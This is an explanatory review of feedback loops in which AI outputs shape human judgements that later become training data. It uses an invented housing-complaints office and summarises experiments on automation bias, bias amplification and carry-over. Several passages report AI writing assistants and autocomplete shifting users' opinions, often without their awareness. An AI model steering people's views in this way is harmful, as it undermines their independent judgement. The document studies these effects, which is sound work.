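# Feedback loops between human-generated data, AI outputs and human judgement in organisations

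## What the loop is and how it differs from model collapse

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, rank or classify learn from the text people wrote, the ratings they gave and the decisions they made. People then read the systems' outputs, often at work, which may change how they later write and decide. A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data that it, or its successor, later learns from. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop on online platforms, where users' choices train a recommender, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training.

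The same circuit can run inside an organisation, with employees in place of users and case files in place of clicks. There it has four links:

1. People produce data.
2. A model learns from the data.
3. People read the model's outputs and change how they judge.
4. The organisation records the changed judgements, and a developer trains the next model on them.

The data in the first and fourth links are both called human-generated data, meaning text, labels, ratings and decisions recorded as the work of people. Much of the difficulty arises because the term applies whether or not an AI system influenced those people.

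### One office, four links

In an invented example, caseworkers in a housing company's complaints office answer tenants who complain about late repairs. For years they wrote every letter themselves, and the archive holds tens of thousands of letters, each recording whether the complaint was upheld and whether the tenant was offered a goodwill payment. That archive can serve as training data, the examples from which a model learns. Each decision is a label, the answer the model should learn to predict. In some fields a label records an event. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use the example of a bank, where the label is whether a borrower repaid. In the complaints office the label is a caseworker's opinion about what a tenant deserved, so the labels change if opinions in the office change.

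The company now wants a model that drafts the letters. It would probably start from a large language model that another firm has built. In the first stage, pre-training, such a model learns from huge quantities of web pages, books and articles to predict the next words of a text. The next stage is fine-tuning, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as adapting the model to a specific task with thousands to millions of labelled examples. Here the examples would be complaints paired with the letters caseworkers wrote in reply.

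Developers may add a human feedback stage. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that people rank alternative outputs, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores outputs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. The method suits judgements that people make easily but cannot write down as rules, and judging the right tone for an apology is surely one of those. The housing company could collect rankings with little effort by showing caseworkers two drafts and logging which one they pick.

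From then on, a caseworker who opens a complaint finds a draft reply waiting. She may rewrite it, edit a sentence or send it as it is. If she would have offered a payment herself but lets the draft's refusal stand, she shows automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The term comes from Mosier and Skitka. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced by an AI system". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, cites a strict measure from a review by Goddard and colleagues, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

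How strong the bias is seems to depend a good deal on who does the judging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited crowd workers from Amazon's online marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four null results came from experts at tasks that fitted their own work, and where studies did find the bias among such experts, the evidence was much weaker. Caseworkers resemble the experts more than the crowd workers, so the larger effects may not transfer to the office. There is a consideration on the other side, though. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that under high pressure or high volume a supervising human can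 become a rubber stamp, even where the organisation formally keeps a person in charge of every decision. (On time pressure, *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the literature inconclusive.)

Automation bias affects the caseworker's decision about the case on her screen. Carry-over is a slower, lasting change in her unaided judgement. After some months of reading drafts, her sense of what a late repair deserves may shift, and she may decide differently even when she has no draft in front of her.

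The letter then goes out under the caseworker's name, and the company files it as hers. Unless the company also records the letter's provenance, meaning where the text came from and what AI output she had seen, nobody can later tell whether she wrote the letter or accepted a draft in four seconds. Two years later, the company fine-tunes its next drafting model on the archive.

In a made-up example, caseworkers offered a goodwill payment in 40 of every 100 complaints about late repairs before they had the tool. The model's drafts offer a payment in 30 of every 100. Caseworkers correct some of the drafts, which raises the rate in the final letters to 33. Occasionally the tool is down or a case is too delicate for it, and a caseworker writes from scratch, but the rate in those letters has fallen to 36. The next model is trained on an archive in which no recent group of letters has the original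 rate of 40.

### A loop in the data and a loop in people

Most of the public worry about AI systems that learn from AI output is about model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare cases and variety. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that generated content tends to leave out the rare content of the original data, so later models train on less and less of it.

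How alarming model collapse is depends on how it is defined. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 publications, some of which conflict. Many prominent papers also assume that developers discard all earlier data after each round and train only on the previous model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic, though they still take the loss of rare cases seriously. The general remedy is to keep human-generated data in the training mix. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when synthetic data is abundant.

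That remedy works as intended only if the human-generated data are independent of the models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who study complex systems at the University of Zaragoza, doubt that the data will stay independent. Language models learn from human-generated data and increasingly shape what people do, so future models will learn from people whom current models have shaped. They write that model collapse is a loop in the data, whereas this loop sits "one step upstream, in people". Developers can keep a corpus clean by retaining old data, filtering out synthetic text or commissioning new human writing, but by their argument these measures cannot make the behaviour recorded in the corpus independent of the models again.

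The made-up figures show how this could happen. If the housing company follows the advice on model collapse and deletes every letter that began as an AI draft, only letters that caseworkers typed from scratch remain. A perfect detector of machine text would correctly pass all of them, but the payment rate in the recent ones is still 36.

The argument is stronger against some protections than others. Letters from before the tool are free of its influence, and the company can keep them as long as it likes. But repair contracts and housing law change, and a letter from 2019 doesn't show how an uninfluenced caseworker would decide a complaint about a heat pump today. Newly commissioned letters are current, but the people writing them may have read drafts for years. The company could look for caseworkers who never used the tool, but it would need to find out whether enough of them remain and whether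 colleagues who did use it have influenced them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno have no measurements of either; their article proposes a programme of research. They define AI delegation narrowly, as adopting an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought, and they concede that most existing studies measure intentions or self-reported use instead.

A fall from 40 to 36 would count as judgement drift, a gradual change in how the same people or the same organisation judge the same kind of case. It would not necessarily be a change for the worse, because the old rate may have been partly due to caseworkers paying the people who complained most forcefully. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that AI advice can improve poor decisions. Calling the drift an error requires an independent check, meaning evidence about the right answer that depends neither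 on the AI nor on people who have read its output.

### Two routes back

Wording and standards from an AI system can return by two routes, the social return and the computational return. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) calls these first-order and second-order recursion, respectively.

Suppose the drafts regularly describe a three-week delay as normal. A team leader likes the phrase and copies it into the office's letter template. New recruits learn the job from the template, and one who has never opened the drafting tool now treats three weeks as normal. Nobody has retrained the model, and if the vendor withdrew it, the standard would stay. Liapis and Panagopoulos place this social return upstream of the computational one because it determines what future training data will contain. They also set a threshold for it. However much text a model generates, the office's language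 changes only if people adopt some of it and keep it in circulation.

The computational return needs a further step, in which a developer trains a model on the letters. Some tools fall in between because they look up material in a company database while they write, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as retrieval-augmented generation. With such a tool, last month's letters can shape this month's drafts even though no developer has changed the model.

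The two routes need different precautions. A rule against training on staff letters would block the computational route but would not affect the template.

### Where the loop sits among other feedback loops

Pagan and colleagues offer the most systematic classification of feedback loops more broadly. They draw on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time, to represent decision-making with machine learning as a chain of components. They sort feedback loops by the component that the final decision changes, and identify five types from 24 papers. The last column of the table gives an example of each type at the housing company.

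| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Complaints office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part next time | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that serves them badly | Tenants who expect a refusal stop complaining |
| Individual | What a person is actually like | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion | Tenants come to accept a three-week wait |
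| Feature | What the system measures about a person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | A rejected complaint stays on the tenant's file and counts in the next case |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan | Complaints that the tool closes by itself never reach the letter archive |
| Outcome | The result that becomes the label | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | A draft refusal leads the caseworker to record a rejection |

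Some of these loops have an adversarial form, in which people deliberately adapt to get a better decision, as tenants would if they learned which phrases lead to a payment. In most of the examples, the person who changes is the one being judged, such as the borrower, the applicant or the reader. The caseworker, however, does the judging, and her judgements supply the labels. Her case fits best as an outcome loop, with something like an individual loop underlying it once her own standards have changed.

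Pagan and colleagues also found that a loop can reduce bias. They simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. Under a sampling loop, one group shrank from 504 users to 89. Under a feature loop, the system gradually corrected an initial error that had understated one group's interests. The results come from starting conditions the researchers chose, but they show that a loop does not always make things worse.

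Scholars described loops like this well before large language models existed. In 1996 the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about looping effects: classifying people changes them, and they in turn change the classification. In 2006 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie showed that financial models can be performative, meaning that they shape the markets they describe. Machine-learning researchers now use the related term performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the subject by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, such as the lender's interest rate in the table, from self-negating ones. In a self-negating loop, a hospital might predict that a patient will soon be readmitted, so staff give extra care and the patient stays at home. Liapis and Panagopoulos see one new feature in generative AI. The older loops worked by classifying or predicting things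 that already existed, while a language model proposes new formulations for people to adopt.

### What would count as proof

Evidence for one link does not establish the whole loop. An experiment showing that people who read AI drafts come to write like the drafts supports the third link, for those people and that task. It does not show whether their writing reached a training set, in what proportion, or whether it changed the next model. The effect may stop if caseworkers correct most of the errors in the drafts, if the company never trains on its archive, or if the old letters outweigh the new.

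According to Pedreschi and colleagues, a full test would have to track, in every round, the outputs people saw, their reactions, and the retraining on choices that earlier outputs had influenced. In 2023, most studies of recommenders fell short of this. They typically recorded users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them, and had no information on how often platforms retrained. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno still found a similar gap in June 2026. Controlled studies had shown that shared use of a generative model can narrow the variety of what a group writes, but they wrote that the closed circuit, in which that narrower writing trains the systems that produced it, "remains unstudied". A laboratory experiment by Glickman and Sharot comes closer than most to a full test, covering three links of the loop.

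To prove the loop exists, the housing company would need to know which draft each caseworker saw, what she did with it, and how she decides a comparable complaint without one. It would also need to know which letters were used to train the next model and how often that model's drafts then offer a payment.

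## A laboratory experiment on three links of the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that reproduced the first three links of the loop. The two psychologists, at University College London, collected judgements from one group of people, trained a model on those judgements, and showed the model's answers to a second group. They chose a task whose right answer they knew in advance, so they could measure error at every stage, which the housing company cannot do.

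### Fifty people, a network and fifty more people

In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and they then said whether its faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, numbered from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy), so every array had a true average. The arrays came in mirrored pairs, so that if one contained face 21, its partner contained face 30. Exactly half the arrays were therefore more sad than happy, and an unbiased person would answer "sad" about half the time.

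The participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot define bias as the gap between this figure and 50%, here 3 percentage points. More than half of this bias came from the first 25 arrays, a quarter of the trials, when participants were new to the task. They answered "sad" 57% of the time in those trials and 52% in the rest.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on the 5,000 arrays and the answers people had given. It answered "sad" for about 65% of 300 new arrays. The bias had grown from 3 percentage points in people's answers to about 15 in the network's. This is bias amplification, in which a model's output has a stronger systematic tendency than the data it learned from. When they trained the network on the true answers instead, it classified 96% of new arrays correctly, so it was capable of the task.

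In the third stage, 50 new people first judged 150 arrays alone. They also began with a slight lean towards "sad", but it faded with practice, and their baseline was 49.9%. They then judged 300 more arrays in six blocks. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer switched 4% of the time.

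Glickman and Sharot were more interested in people's first answers, given before they saw the network's answer to the same array. These answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block and 61.4% in the last, averaging 56.3% across all six. By the last block, people had moved about three quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's rate. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether they would have moved further.

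Glickman and Sharot describe this as an increase in people's initial bias. That seems slightly inaccurate for this group, since their bias was gone by the end of the baseline. The network had learned from an error that people made as beginners and mostly grew out of, and it passed on a stronger version to people who had already stopped making it. An office archive could have a similar effect if it holds many decisions from when the staff were new to a type of case.

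### Why the network exaggerates a small lean

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network was using the lean to improve its score, and that it would do so more when the labels were noisy, meaning inconsistent across similar cases. They tested this by training the network on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
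|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the bottom row, the labels are random. The faces carry no information about them, so using the faces doesn't improve the network's predictions. If 53 of 100 labels are "sad", the network matches 53 by always answering "sad", but only about 50 by answering "sad" at random 53% of the time (53% of the 53 sad labels plus 47% of the 47 happy ones). Training rewards matches, so the network ends up calling every array sad, and its bias is 50 points.

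Now take 100 labels that are all true except for three, where a happy array carries the label "sad". There are again 53 sad labels, and always answering "sad" would again match 53 of them. But the faces are now an excellent guide, and a network that reads them correctly matches 97. It has no reason to fall back on the commoner answer. (If the three switched labels were scattered at random, a network that read every face perfectly would have no bias at all. The actual network had a bias of 3 points.)

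The participants' labels fall between these extremes, because people who see 12 faces for half a second make many mistakes. Suppose that 70 of 100 arrays are clear enough for the network to pick up a pattern in people's answers, and that people and the network both call 35 of these sad. The other 30 look ambiguous, and people called 18 of them sad and 12 happy, so there are 35 + 18 = 53 sad labels in total. The network matches the most labels on the ambiguous arrays by answering "sad" every time, which gives 35 + 30 = 65 sad answers. The split between clear and ambiguous arrays is invented, but the example shows how a network can turn 53 into 65 without any preference for sad faces beyond what is in the labels.

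The argument depends on the network picking the most likely answer for each array. A system that estimated the probability of each answer and then chose at random in those proportions would, if its estimates were good, answer "sad" about 53% of the time. Amplification of this kind therefore requires both noisy labels and a rule that picks the most likely answer.

Both are plausible in the complaints office. Caseworkers offered a goodwill payment in 40 of every 100 complaints, and the files may contain little about why one tenant received a payment and a similar one did not. A model that picks the most likely decision would then refuse payment in most of the unclear cases. This is one way the invented drafts could offer payments in only 30 of every 100 cases, although nobody had told the model to be stricter.

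### Human partners and false labels

People influence one another too, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. In the second stage, 50 people viewed 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Ten arrays per person is a small sample, and people have a lifetime of experience with faces, whereas the network had only its training data. However, a supplementary experiment found the same difference between people and the network when both learned from identical datasets.

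The researchers then showed these human answers to another 50 people, whose own first answers barely moved, from 50.6% at baseline to 51.5%.

However, the human answers in this version were less biased than the network's in the original, and the participants knew that the answers came from a person. Glickman and Sharot separated the effects of these two differences by recruiting two more groups of 50 and misinforming them about the source of the answers.

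| Source of the answers | What the researchers told participants | Switches after a disagreement | "Sad" in own first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI algorithm | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another participant | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | An AI algorithm | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another participant | 11% | No significant trend |

People's beliefs about the source had a large effect on how often they switched to its answer. When they thought it was an AI, they switched about a third of the time, whether or not it was one. The slower change in their own first answers depended on both the actual source and its label, and was largest when a biased network was labelled as an AI.

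The second row is the most relevant to an office. People who thought the network was another participant still absorbed about half as much of its bias as people who knew it was an AI. A new recruit who learns the job from a colleague's letters is in a similar position if many of those letters began as AI drafts. The result suggests she would pick up some of the AI's bias, though less than someone who uses the tool openly.

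### Accurate advice, biased advice and what people noticed

In a second experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They did this alone and then alongside three algorithms. One algorithm was always correct, another overstated the rightward share by 25 percentage points on average, and the third made errors of about the same size but in both directions. All three were simple programs whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance, so this experiment does not include the link from human data to a model.

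Participants gave their own estimate, and decided how much weight to put on the algorithm's, before its answer appeared, so they could not copy it. Even so, their estimates leaned rightward by 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 points at baseline. The algorithm with errors in both directions produced no significant lean, which suggests that people were picking up the direction of the errors and not just becoming less accurate by working with an inaccurate algorithm.

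The correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up in which 50 people worked only with that algorithm for five blocks, the improvement averaged 3.6 points and grew over time. A matching follow-up with the biased algorithm produced an average bias of 5 points, which also grew. These effects are modest given that the biased algorithm was wrong by 25 points, and much weaker than the effect with the faces. But they show that algorithms could improve people's judgements as well as bias them, and Glickman and Sharot state that their results do not imply that every interaction with AI makes people more biased.

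At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one highest, and the biased one about the same as the one with scattered errors. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the biased and accurate algorithms had been equally influential. This meant putting a shift in bias and a gain in accuracy on a common scale, and there is no obviously right way to do that, but the two methods they used gave the same answer. The safer reading is that participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, so a caseworker's assurance that the drafts haven't changed her mind is weak evidence that they haven't.

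### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial-grade image generator. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. According to the labour statistics they cite, men of all ethnic groups make up 44% of financial managers in the United States.

In each of 100 trials, participants saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the 100 participants then saw 100 screens of generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the other half saw abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task. The share of choices going to White men rose from 32% to 38% in the group that had seen managers and went from 28% to 27% in the fractal group.

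This task is closer to ordinary life than judging arrays of faces, but harder to interpret. People who have just looked at 300 pictures of financial managers, and are then asked who looks like a financial manager, may well guess what the experiment is about. The fractals do not control for that. Generated pictures showing a realistic mix of managers would have been a better comparison. The question also has no definite right answer, as Glickman and Sharot acknowledge. Because the participants had no part in producing the data behind Stable Diffusion, the experiment tests only the third link, from a model's output to people's judgement. A follow-up with slight changes to the task gave the same result.

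### How much of the loop the experiment covers

The evidence for the chain from people to network to people comes from 100 of the study's 1,401 participants, 50 at each end. More than half of the 1,401 took part in supplementary experiments, and most of the others were in the control groups or the experiments with dots and managers.

Glickman and Sharot also did not close the loop by training a second network on the answers of the people whom the first had influenced. If they had, the reasoning about noisy labels suggests that the second network would say "sad" more than 65% of the time, because its training labels would already be more biased towards that answer. But people who imitate a network may become more consistent with one another, which would make the labels less noisy and weaken the next network's amplification of the bias. The result would also depend on which answers the researchers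 kept. The final answers, given after people had switched to agree with the network, would presumably be more biased than the first ones, and they correspond to the final letter that an office files. A single pass through three links cannot settle what happens over many rounds, which is a mathematical question as well as an empirical one.

The change in people's judgement may not last. Glickman and Sharot recorded people's first answer to each array before showing them the network's, though in a session where people kept seeing its answers. This comes close to measuring carry-over, but they did not bring people back later to judge faces without the network. They say that whether the effect persists needs further research.

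The participants were also poorly placed to resist the network's influence. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had no professional experience of the task. They saw the network's answers but never the correct ones, so they had little chance of discovering that the network was biased. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) criticises most experiments on people working with AI for preventing participants from learning how reliable the AI is. People who get feedback along with explanations from the AI tend to benefit from the combination.

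How much this weakens the result depends on the workplace. A radiologist may eventually learn from the pathology laboratory whether a shadow was a tumour. But a caseworker never finds out what a tenant's three-week wait for a boiler was worth, so in that respect she is more like the participants judging faces than her experience would suggest.

### Other experiments on learning bias from AI

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people that provide evidence on whether AI advice always pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Participants saw faces of young White men and women and chose, from a short list, the character traits that fitted their first impression. An earlier group had rated how strongly each trait was associated with men or with women,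 so the researchers could calculate how stereotyped a set of choices was. Participants first made 24 choices alone, which were already somewhat stereotyped, and then made 24 more with recommendations they believed came from an AI system.

The researchers had prepared the recommendations themselves. Some participants saw recommendations that gave every man traits associated with men and every woman traits associated with women, and their bias grew. Others saw the reverse, and their bias reversed within two dozen faces. This suggests that people don't only absorb what they already believe.

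Counter-stereotypical recommendations had a weaker effect, though. In the first experiment, participants took on 37% of the bias available in stereotypical recommendations and 21% of that in counter-stereotypical ones. In a repeat with nearly twice as many people per group, recruited from a different website, the figures were 46% and 29%. The difference came mainly from participants' greater reluctance to apply typically female traits to men. They accepted recommendations of typically male traits for women as readily as stereotypical ones.

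In the last two experiments, short character descriptions replaced the bare traits. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, wrote them around traits that the researchers supplied. The descriptions made counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive, and its effect no longer differed statistically significantly from that of stereotypical advice. Neutral descriptions removed participants' bias entirely in one experiment but not in the other, where the model had more freedom over the wording and participants picked the neutral traits less often.

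The unequal pull matters more for the loop than the reversal does. If people accept advice more readily when it agrees with a common stereotype, they will accept more from a model that exaggerates the stereotype than from one that corrects it. But Allan and colleagues set the direction of the bias by hand, and the recommendations stayed on screen while people chose. Their results measure uptake, the share of AI output that people accept, but not how the same people would judge the next face without a recommendation.

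*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides a stricter test of this. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. Most classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more without help. Vicente and Matute wanted to know whether people would keep making the AI's errors without it, and whether a warning would prevent this. Glickman and Sharot had suggested that raising awareness might help, but had not tested it.

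Warning people about the AI's errors helped. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less, and acquired less of its bias, than those who read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped in the second experiment. In the third, however, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who did the whole task unassisted. The AI therefore made people worse at classifying samples, even though the rule was simple enough to apply without help.

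People do not always pick up an AI system's flaws in the same form. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged images of cells, saw an AI's predictions for 100 of them in place of the true answers, and then judged 180 more without feedback. Their calibration, the match between how sure they said they were and how often they were right, improved even though the AI's own calibration was poor. This does not contradict the experiment with faces, because that experiment concerned a lean towards one answer, which is a different property from calibration.

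None of these experiments repeats the full chain from people to network to people, and no independent team appears to have done so by October 2026. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins fears that too many studies in this field are too expensive to replicate. This one would be fairly cheap to repeat, since the participants worked online for £7.50 to £9 an hour plus a small bonus, and Glickman and Sharot have published their data. A team that repeated it could also add the missing step by training a second network on the third group's answers and counting how often it outputs "sad".

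## How reading AI output changes a person's own judgement

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who judged faces alongside a network changed in two ways. They sometimes switched to its answer, and their own first answers gradually moved towards its bias. These are separate effects, often accompanied by a third, and each enters a feedback loop in a different way.

### Deferring, anchoring and carry-over

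Suppose a tenant has waited five weeks for a new boiler, and a caseworker who saw only the complaint would offer £120. The drafting tool suggests £40. If she still thinks £120 is right but lets £40 stand, she defers, which changes the decision but not her opinion. If she sees the £40 while working out what the case deserves, she may arrive at £80 and sincerely believe in it. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. A month later the tool is down, and she offers £90 for a similar complaint because the tool's earlier suggestion still influences her judgement, an effect called carry-over.

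Deferring and anchoring happen only when the person sees a suggestion, so they stop when the tool is off. They contribute to the feedback loop only if the company records the £40 or the £80 as her decision and a developer later trains a model on it. Carry-over also affects the letters she writes without any tool.

Researchers can use timing to separate the effects. If people answer first and see the advice afterwards, a switch is either deference or a genuine change of mind about that case. Most experiments show the case and the advice together, which mixes deference with anchoring, and researchers can't tell from the final answer how much each contributed. They can detect carry-over only on a later case without advice.

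### Following advice on the case in hand

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people follow a racially biased hiring tool. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people for interview. Four of the candidates were qualified: two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

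The recommendations were simulated. At the moderate level, they were as biased as the researchers had found three real language models to be when ranking résumés, in either the same direction or the opposite one. At the severe level, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner.

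| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the tool was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, people choosing candidates for low-status jobs followed it slightly less closely. In that case, 85% chose mostly White candidates when the tool recommended only White candidates, and 14% did so when it recommended only non-White candidates.

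These are very large effects, but the design made agreement easy. The researchers had picked work histories that earlier raters judged about equally good, so the recommendation broke a tie, and participants could see no downside to following it. Candidates on a real shortlist usually differ in merit, which can give people a reason to reject the advice. Participants also had little chance to spot the bias, since each saw only three screens with recommendations, at different levels of bias. Wilson and colleagues dropped 345 of the original 2,300 trials because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying attention. The researchers then dropped more trials because of an error in the recommendation rates, which left 1,526.

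Allan and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that advice often influenced people more when it fitted a stereotype than when it went against one. The hiring experiment did not show the same pattern. For high-status jobs, both kinds of advice had almost equal influence, and participants who called the recommendations unimportant resisted severe bias better when it fitted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is because such bias is more obvious. So it is not safe to assume that people will generally favour AI advice that fits existing stereotypes.

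The trial without AI always came first, so the experiment measured the combined effect of deference and anchoring, and it could not detect whether the AI's influence carried over to later decisions made without it. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, relate the result to feedback loops, but that link holds only if an employer keeps the choices and someone trains a model on them.

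In labelling work, people's choices are themselves training data. Developers often save time by having a model propose a label, which a person then confirms or corrects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure attributed to an AI system, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and they used expert answers to score responses to the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggested figure.

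Participants handled about two thirds of the suggestions correctly. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Nobody worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how many missed errors were due to deference or anchoring and how many to the difficulty of the tables.

One comparison isolates a cause. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. They missed more wrong figures but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in a fuller statistical analysis. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss that more of their errors agreed with the AI. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot in which errors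 were more systematic when people corrected suggestions than when they labelled alone. Models learn systematic errors more easily than scattered ones.

### Writing with a model

A writing tool can change both the text and the writer's opinion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the text in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to work without a language model and 55 to have one available to use as they liked. A second model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

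Of the 55, the researchers classed 28 as light users, who wrote most of the text themselves and at most consulted the model for information or criticism. Their essays resembled those of the group without it. Among the heavy users, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. (This is a relative increase, not a rise of 68.9 percentage points.)

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to rely on it. Those without a firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the essays fail to convey what the writers thought, but they did not separately ask participants for their views on money. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about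 as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. That looks like deference, since they noticed a difference and submitted the text regardless. Whether or not an essay reflected what its writer thought, an archive would record it as the writer's view.

In a second analysis, the same researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change an essay's argument. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. No person reviewed these edits, so they show the kind of change a writer would need to catch but do not measure how often writers miss one.

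*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) examined whether an AI writing assistant can change its users' opinions. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion. Technology Networks' *Using AI Can Shift Your Opinion* reports that the team also saw people swayed on a different topic.

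*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved both what people wrote and their answers in a later survey towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of it. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept suggestions are composing the biased argument themselves, and psychologists already know that arguing for a position can make someone believe it.

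Participants took the survey after the writing task, so this result is closer to carry-over than anything in the hiring or labelling experiments. However, the survey covered the issue they had just written about, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with their own paragraph. The result does not show how they would judge a new case.

### Errors that outlast the advice

The clearest evidence of carry-over to new cases comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Vicente and Matute devised the tissue-sample task from the previous section, in which the right diagnosis depends on whether most cells are dark or light. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, some with help from a simulated AI and some without. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students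 with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The spread was wide (the standard deviation was 3.2), so the average probably combines many students who ignored the bad advice with some who nearly always took it.

In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples, and half of the people used the AI. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without it, and those who had used the AI kept making its errors.

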